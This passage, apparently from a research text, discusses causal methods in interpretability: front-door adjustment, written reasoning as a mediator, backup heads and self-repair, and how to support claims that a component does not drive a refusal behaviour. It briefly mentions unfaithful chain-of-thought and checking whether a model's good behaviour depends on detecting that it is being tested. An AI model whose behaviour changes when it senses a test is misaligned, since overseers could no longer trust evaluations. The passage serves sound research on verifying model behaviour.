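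The inner sum is a problem for neural networks because it requires every value of M to occur with every value of A. *MediPFN* (Bo and Hu, 2026), a paper on estimating indirect effects, explicitly requires each possible value of the mediator to have a positive probability at each value of the treatment. If M is a function of A alone, this is impossible unless M is constant. For example, suppose A reaches the score through a component M = A, so that Y = M + 3B. The formula requires the distribution of scores on prompts with M = 1 and A = 0, but no such prompts exist.

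The front-door method can recover the effect if M has an input of its own. Let M = A + N, where N is a random bit unrelated to everything else. M rises by 1 for each unit of A. Among recordings with the same A, only N changes M, and the score rises by 1 for each unit of M. Multiplying the two slopes gives the correct effect, 1. Like the instrumental-variable method, the front-door method needs an independent source of variation, but in the mediator rather than the component. An ordinary forward pass has no noise, so N would have to come from the prompt.

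Even then, a transformer has no good choice of M. A single later component doesn't intercept every path, because the residual stream carries A's output around it. The whole residual stream at a later layer does, but it also contains whatever U contributed by other routes, which leaves the back-door path A ← U → M open.

### Written reasoning as a mediator

Two papers apply the front-door formula to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, treat the prompt as the cause, the written reasoning as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. The hidden shared cause of prompt and answer is a latent concept or implicit line of reasoning, which they trace to biases in the training corpus. Their method has four steps:

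1. Ask the model the same question many times and collect the written reasoning.
2. Group similar pieces of reasoning, and use each group's share as the probability of that reasoning.
3. For a typical text from each group, find worked examples that resemble it and ask the model again with these examples in the prompt.
4. Take a weighted vote over the answers.

Zhao and colleagues extend the idea to questions that come with background documents. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to find the middle name of an actress in the cast of *Hairspray*. A majority vote over five attempts gave the wrong actress's name, but their method chose the right name. Both papers report better accuracy than earlier prompting methods on several datasets.

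The causal graph behind these methods is hard to defend. It has an arrow from the hidden cause to the prompt, but the user writes the prompt, and nothing inside a fixed model can affect it. Implicit reasoning comes after the prompt, so the arrow should point the other way. Questions and answers in the training corpus share causes, and the model may have learned a misleading association from them. But if that association leads the model to a wrong answer, the wrong answer is still an effect of the prompt. Running the model on a prompt is already an intervention on the prompt, so there is no confounding for the front-door formula to remove.

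The mediator also fails the criterion, because the written reasoning does not intercept every directed path from the prompt to the answer. The model's hidden states at the prompt's tokens feed into both the reasoning and the answer, which gives the prompt a route to the answer that bypasses the written text. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that answers often do not follow from the reasoning written before them. They also say that they ignore any arrows between the hidden cause and the reasoning to simplify the graph, although latent reasoning would presumably affect the written reasoning.

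Zhao and colleagues make a further simplification that removes the front-door correction altogether. Because the question q is fixed, they drop the sum over other questions, which is the part of the formula that deals with confounding. With e for the background documents, r for the reasoning and y for the answer, what remains is

Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | q, e) P(y | r, q, e) = Σ_e P(e) P(y | q, e).

The reasoning no longer appears on the right-hand side, which is the ordinary back-door formula with the documents as the adjustment set. Zhao and colleagues also describe an earlier method, DeCoT, which uses the documents as an instrument for the effect of the reasoning on the answer. A valid instrument would affect the answer only through the reasoning, but the documents are still in the prompt when the model writes its answer, so it can read them directly.

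The methods may still improve accuracy. Sampling many answers, grouping them and adding relevant worked examples could all help whatever the causal graph looks like, so better accuracy is not evidence for the graph.

A simpler way to study the effect of written reasoning is to keep the prompt fixed, edit the reasoning and let the model answer. Fixing the exact prompt fixes the hidden states at its tokens, so they can no longer make the reasoning and the answer vary together. Even unedited samples are informative, because differences between them come only from the random choice of tokens. This works for the reasoning as a whole, but a single sentence can still share causes with the answer, since the sentences before it affect both.

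*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with attribution graphs of the computation behind it. These graphs consist of input, feature and output nodes. If a step in the reasoning has no counterpart in the graph, the model may not have carried it out, or the transcoder may have missed the features involved.

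### What an intervention on the component leaves open

Intervening to set the value of component A removes the bias that a hidden shared cause would introduce into estimates of A's total effect. This holds whether the hidden cause is an earlier component, a missed feature, an attention pattern or the topic of the prompt.

The intervention does not show what A represents. Suppose U records whether a request mentions a weapon and V records whether it asks for instructions. A researcher whose prompts never ask for instructions would see A = U and label A a weapon feature. Changing A by one unit changes the score by 1 whether or not the label is correct. Labels usually come from the prompts on which a component is most active. This is evidence of association, so the labels can be confounded by any shared cause in those prompts. The word "feature" adds to the confusion because, as Joshi and colleagues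 point out, it can refer to a neuron, a direction, an element of an autoencoder's dictionary or a node in a circuit, and each use carries different assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable.

Setting A also does not identify the path that carries its effect. Bo and Hu's conditions for splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts require that the mediator and the outcome have no hidden shared causes, and randomising the treatment does not remove such causes. Suppose a researcher sets A at random, records the component C = A + W, which affects nothing, and leaves W out of the graph. The researcher correctly estimates the total effect of A as 1. To find the part that bypasses C, the researcher holds C fixed in the analysis and gets a slope of −2, because C is a collider. The researcher would then conclude that A lowers the score by 2 directly and raises it by 3 through C. Setting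 C as well as A would show that C carries none of the effect.

Interventions can also test the arrows of an attribution graph. Der and colleagues tested the 40 strongest arrows between layers in each of their graphs, covering 300 conversations. Pushing the activations along the earlier feature's direction almost always moved the later feature in the predicted direction. Ameisen and colleagues compared the full pattern of changes after an intervention in the original model with the pattern in its replacement. The two were similar one layer after the intervention, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Both tests support arrows in the graph, but neither can reveal a route that the graph leaves out, and an edit may act through such a route. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that appear causal under intervention because they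 manipulate spurious pathways in the network, and cautions against relying on high intervention accuracy alone.

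## Supporting the claim that a component does not drive a behaviour

Leaving a component or an arrow out of a graph is a causal claim and needs evidence, just as including one does. Researchers make negative claims when they prune a circuit, or when they argue that a model's good behaviour doesn't depend on detecting that it is being tested. Three kinds of evidence can support these claims.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
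|---|---|---|
| The graph has no directed path from the component to the behaviour | No setting of the component changes the behaviour on any prompt | Whether the graph is right |
| Setting the component does not change the behaviour | No total effect for the tested prompts and values while the rest of the network is intact | Other prompts and values, and whether other components hid the effect |
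| The association disappears after adjustment | No average effect over the recorded values, if the graph is right and overlap holds | Effects of values that never occur in the recordings |

In the toy network, the component C = A + W has no outgoing arrow, so no setting of C can change the refusal score on any prompt. An intervention supports a narrower claim, about the settings tested. For example, setting A to 2 instead of 1 never changes the decision to refuse, but setting it to 0 sometimes does.

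If we delete the arrow A → Y, adjusting for U correctly shows that A has no effect. But adjusting for U in the original network also suggests that A has no effect on the decision to refuse, which is wrong and happens because overlap fails. Adjusting for all of a component's parents would suggest that no component affects the behaviour.

### Where a transformer has no path

A missing path is the strongest of these grounds, but it is rare in transformers because the residual stream almost always gives a component a path to the output at its own token position.

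Missing paths are more common between two components. Within one forward pass, a component cannot affect earlier layers or earlier token positions, and heads in the same layer cannot affect each other, nor can hidden units of the same MLP.

A few components also have no path to the model's prediction of the token after the prompt. In a transformer whose last layer applies attention before its MLP, no later attention can move that MLP's output to another position. On a 100-token prompt, the MLP's outputs at the first 99 positions therefore cannot affect the next token.

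These restrictions apply to a single forward pass. When a model writes an answer, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a component in the last layer can affect the first layer one token later. A researcher who measures refusal over a whole answer can rule out far fewer paths.

### Backup and cancellation

Because paths are so rarely missing, most negative claims rely on interventions. An ablation may leave the behaviour unchanged because the component is irrelevant, but there are two other possible explanations.

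Removing a component that drives a behaviour may have no effect if another component acts as a backup. Suppose the last step of the toy network were Y = max(A, B) instead of A + 3B. On the prompt U = 0, V = 1, W = 1, both components equal 1, and so does the score. Setting either A or B to 0 leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the score depends only on A and B.

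A component can also have zero total effect because its effects through different paths cancel. Suppose the network has another component F = A, and the score is Y = A − F + 3B. Each unit of A adds 1 to the score directly and subtracts 1 through F, so setting A never changes the score. A's total effect is therefore zero, but the score still depends on A, since changing A while holding F at its recorded value moves the score by 1 per unit.

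Removing both components reveals a backup but not a cancellation, because removing A and F together leaves the score at 3B, just as removing A alone does. To reveal the cancellation, the researcher has to hold F fixed while changing A, or remove F first and then test A again.

### Self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with all other layers held at their usual values. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and the later layers change in response. They repeated each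 replacement with 15 other prompts.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares a layer's direct effect on the score of the top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also disrupts later layers. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer increased the contribution of a later attention layer, a response known as the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

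In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. A 2022 study of backup heads in GPT-2 suggested that models learn such backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only explanation.

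The study covers only one model and one kind of question, and it ablates whole layers. But if compensation restores 70% of a loss, a component that contributes 1 point appears to contribute only 0.3. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect above 0.5 would then discard it.

### Backup heads

The best-known backups are attention heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, and Wang and colleagues also found eight backup name movers.

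Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups mask the effect of removing the three name movers. The removal lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their usual outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, the removal therefore lowered the preference by about 0.85, three times as much as with it.

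Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. For example, suppose the score is Y = max(2P, Q), where P = Q = 1 and Q is the backup, and a third component, R = 1, is unused. Q and R have the same activation, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and the score's gradient with respect to each is zero. They differ only once P is removed, because removing Q then lowers the score from 1 to 0.

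The method therefore measures each candidate's effect with the main components present and again with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. The ranking's score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that disturb the output about as much lowered the score to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

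The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The growth in a head's effect correlated positively with how much the head compensated in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat the next most obvious candidates in only five. The method also requires the researcher to know the main components in advance, so it cannot rule out a backup for a component that nobody has found.

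### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation is already present in the intact model, although the word "backup" suggests a component that is idle until something breaks. In their view, some components constantly counteract a signal, and ablating the signal removes what they were counteracting.

They tested this on judging whether a statement is true or false, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Each true statement had a matching false one, and the researchers set these neurons to values along the line between their activations on the two statements. A dose of λ = 1 is the normal activation, λ = −1 is the activation on the other statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between.

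For a later component r, they found that its contribution to the correct verdict is approximately

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r does not depend on the dose, and γ_r is negative if r opposes the signal. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The same law held for seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit, all with negative slopes.

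A negative claim based only on ordinary runs can miss a component's dependence on the signal. If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −0.5, the component contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = −1. It looks irrelevant on ordinary runs, but its contribution changes steadily with the signal rather than switching on at some point.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that ordinary ablations apply uncontrolled doses. If v is the value that the ablation sets, m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the normal one, the dose is

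λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a component like A is 1 on a prompt, and the researcher sets it to 0. If the component is 0 on the matching prompt, the dose is −1, which is a full swap. If it is 2 there, the dose is 3, so the ablation exaggerates the difference between the prompts. An average over both kinds of pair could be near zero because the ablation weakens the signal on some prompts and strengthens it on others.

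It is too early to accept this as a general explanation of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. They fitted each line to three doses and checked it at two doses in between, and they note that this does not rule out other smooth curves. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that removing ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M increased the net contribution of backup heads and almost stopped the heads that normally suppress copying from doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so the backup heads must also react to indirect changes.

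### Overdetermination and chains that do not carry through

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces these problems to how most interpretability experiments define a cause, as something without which the effect would not have occurred. Philosophers have long known that this definition fails when an effect has several sufficient causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock, both rocks hit a bottle at once, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without one of the rocks, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break.

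This is overdetermination, as in Y = max(A, B). Mueller distinguishes it from preemption, in which one cause keeps the other from acting, as when Suzy's rock arrives first. He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Preemption is easier to detect because a researcher can remove a known cause and see what takes over, whereas with overdetermination the researcher hasn't found a first cause to remove.

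Activations vary continuously, so most causes arguably have some measurable effect even when others are present. Researchers can still miss them, because they usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold. Two neurons that both push a third close to its maximum, for example, may each have an effect below the threshold. Mueller accepts that contributions usually add up, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But he argues that missing such causes matters, because some kinds of behaviour may be stored redundantly more often than others, and researchers would systematically miss those kinds.

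His main remedy is to ablate components where they are active and also raise components' activations where they are inactive, much as denoising complements noising. This would find both components in the max example. But it shows only that a component can produce the behaviour, not that it normally does.

Mueller's second argument is about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

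The toy network contains such a chain. V affects A on every prompt, and A affects the decision to refuse on some of them. When U = 1, V = 0 and W = 0, for example, setting A to 0 turns a refusal into compliance. But changing V never changes the decision. When U = 0, the score stays below 7 whatever V is. When U = 1, V can only move A between 1 and 2, and the model refuses in both cases.

V therefore does not drive the decision, but it doesn't follow that A doesn't. The reverse inference fails too, since the arrows from V to A and from A to the decision do not establish that V affects the decision. According to Mueller, effects do carry through a chain if the middle variable lies on every path from the first variable to the last, and the first can bring the middle one to every value it can take. A lies on every path from V to the decision, but V alone cannot bring A to 0 when U is 1. Mueller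 expects the condition to fail for most neurons, heads and learned features, because many other components influence each of them and many paths go around them.

Removing every component that has no effect on the output can therefore leave a circuit incomplete. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It contained a feature for "the next item" in layer 3, but nothing leading to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome, and found a chain of features for particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Without these features, the circuit doesn't explain how the model arrives at "the next item", even if removing each one barely changes the final output.

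### Two variables that are always equal

A component may also be wrongly ruled out, or wrongly identified as a cause, because it always matches another component on the tested prompts. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a model with two variables that are equal on every input considered, although only one of them determines the output. The post argues that a simplified model can represent the wrong variable as the cause and still count as a valid causal abstraction. The post's definition requires only that each intervention on the simplified model have some counterpart in the original with a matching result. An edit that changes both variables at once would be such a counterpart.

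Suppose P = U and Q = V, and U = V in every prompt. P and Q are then equal in every recording, so adjusting for one leaves no variation in the other. The table compares three ways the score could depend on P and Q. All three give a score of 3 when U = V = 1 and 0 when U = V = 0.

| Formula for the score | Set P to 0 | Set Q to 0 | Set both to 0 | Prompt with U = 1, V = 0 | Prompt with U = 0, V = 1 |
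|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3P | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 × max(P, Q) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5P + 1.5Q | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The three columns of edits start from a prompt with U = V = 1. Setting Q to 0 has no effect if Q is unused or if P and Q back each other up. Setting only P to 0 distinguishes these two cases. The last two columns show that unedited prompts on which U and V differ also distinguish all three formulas.

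One reader of the post suggested adding the condition "the two variables are equal" to the simplified model. The reply was that this would make the model's predictions correct but would not make it a good explanation of the mechanism. The reply is right for a claim that Q does not drive the behaviour, because an experimenter can edit Q alone to test whether the network uses it, even on prompts where the two variables are always equal.

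Refusal studies can easily create this problem. If every harmful prompt is also phrased as a question, a component that detects harm and one that detects questions may be active on exactly the same prompts. To distinguish them, the study needs harmless questions and harmful requests that are not questions.

### Are learned features necessary?

Two studies from July 2026 test whether removing a learned feature has any effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, because it is clear what such a feature should affect. They removed one feature at a time from the residual stream on 4,096 passages of web text, measured how much the model's score for the feature's word fell, and compared the fall with that for other features of similar strength. They tested every layer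 in seven combinations of a language model and a set of autoencoders, and the single-word features had a significantly larger effect in 178 of the 208 layers.

That is good evidence that these features are not inert as a group. It is weaker evidence about individual features, since many of the effects were tiny. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, about half of the total, the average fall was 0.06 points, and only 13% changed the score by more than 0.1. For features that respond to numbers, the average was 0.52, and 58% exceeded 0.1.

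The 30 layers without a significant result are not evidence of no effect either. For Gemma 3 1B, one set of autoencoders gave significant results in 9 of 26 layers, and another set did in 18 of 25. A researcher with only the first set might have concluded that most layers have no features that matter for single words.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word was still easy to read from the same layer after the removal. The word's rank among all words stayed within about twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features with the LlamaScope autoencoders, and for 62% to 71% with the GemmaScope autoencoders for Gemma 2. They call the LlamaScope features "locally redundant".

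The full-depth tests of LlamaScope and GemmaScope used different language models, so the difference may not come from the autoencoders. The test also leaves the error node in place. If an autoencoder feature captures only part of the information about a word, the rest may remain in the error, and the word would stay readable without any other feature compensating.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good and a deliberately poor autoencoder on it, and matched each true feature with the learned feature most similar in direction. Bal counted a match as inert if the learned feature was never active on 500 inputs that contained the true feature.

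In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matches were inert, but only one of those 17 passed the usual similarity threshold. The abstract's claim that up to 77% of the features that pass the threshold are inert is therefore misleading, because that figure is based on all 22 matches. When Bal repeated the experiment, 3 of the 18 matches that passed were inert in the poor autoencoder, and 2 of 22 in the good one.

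The inert matches show that ablating a feature can have no effect even when steering it has a strong one. The network had stored some pairs of true features as opposite ends of one direction. The autoencoder learned a single feature for each such direction, and this feature was active only for the positive end. Ablating it on inputs from the negative end changed nothing, because its value was already 0. But forcing it to a negative value raised the output for the negative-end feature about 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. The zero effect of ablation was also not evidence against the true feature, which the network represented well.

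Bal then tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Even with a lower similarity threshold, only seven had a matching learned feature, and one of these was inert. One in seven is 14%, but a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.4% to 58%. The test shows that inert features occur in a published autoencoder, but not how common they are.

### A procedure for negative claims

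A researcher who wants to claim that a component does not drive a behaviour can proceed as follows:

1. Say whether the claim is about the total effect or about every path, and state the smallest effect that would matter. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Check whether the architecture permits a path. If it does, check that the component is active and varies on the tested prompts.
3. Set the component to several values that it takes on other prompts. Remove it where it is active and raise it where it is inactive.
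4. Repeat the test after removing the components already known to drive the behaviour. To look for cancellation, hold later components at their recorded values.
5. Add prompts that separate the component from others that are correlated with it, or edit each one alone.
6. Report the effect on each prompt, along with an interval for the average.

Averages alone are not enough to support this claim, because opposite effects on different prompts can cancel, as they do when mean ablation of A leaves the average score unchanged. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two cases from real models. In one, a learned feature seemed important for choosing the correct name across a collection of prompts, but it was involved in only one of the two sentence patterns. In the other, a steering vector had a smooth average effect on a collection that tests opinions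 about gun rights, but a significant share of the examples moved in the opposite direction. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean.

A negative claim needs a confidence interval because a result may be non-significant only because too few prompts were tested. Suppose the smallest average effect of interest is 0.1 points. A researcher ablates a component on 400 prompts and finds an average change of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.6. This result is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, which supports the claim that the average effect is smaller than 0.1. With 25 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the result would also be non-significant, but the interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.3, which is too wide to support that claim.

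Even then, a standard deviation of 0.6 means that the component changes the score by much more than 0.1 on many individual prompts. To support a claim about individual prompts, the researcher needs to count how many have a change in score larger than a stated limit. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts does, the researcher can be 95% confident that the change would exceed the limit on fewer than about 1% of prompts from the same population.

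Joint ablations are harder to test exhaustively. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Testing all the pairs is feasible in a model of this size, but testing every larger set is not, so a negative claim should name the sets that the researcher removed. Such a claim might read, "On prompts from this collection, replacing this head's output with its output on another prompt changed the average score by less than 0.1, both in the intact model and after removing the three name movers. It changed the score by more than 0.5 on fewer than 1% of prompts."
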